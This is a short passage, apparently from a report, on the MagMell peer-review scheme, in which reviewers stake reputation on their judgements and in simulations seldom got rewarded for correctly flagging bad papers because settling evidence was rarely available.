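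MagMell also asks reviewers to stake some of their own reputation on their judgements. If later evidence supports a judgement, the reviewer gets the stake back with a gain. In the simulations, the evidence needed to settle a criticism was seldom available, so a reviewer who correctly identified a bad paper would usually get no reward.
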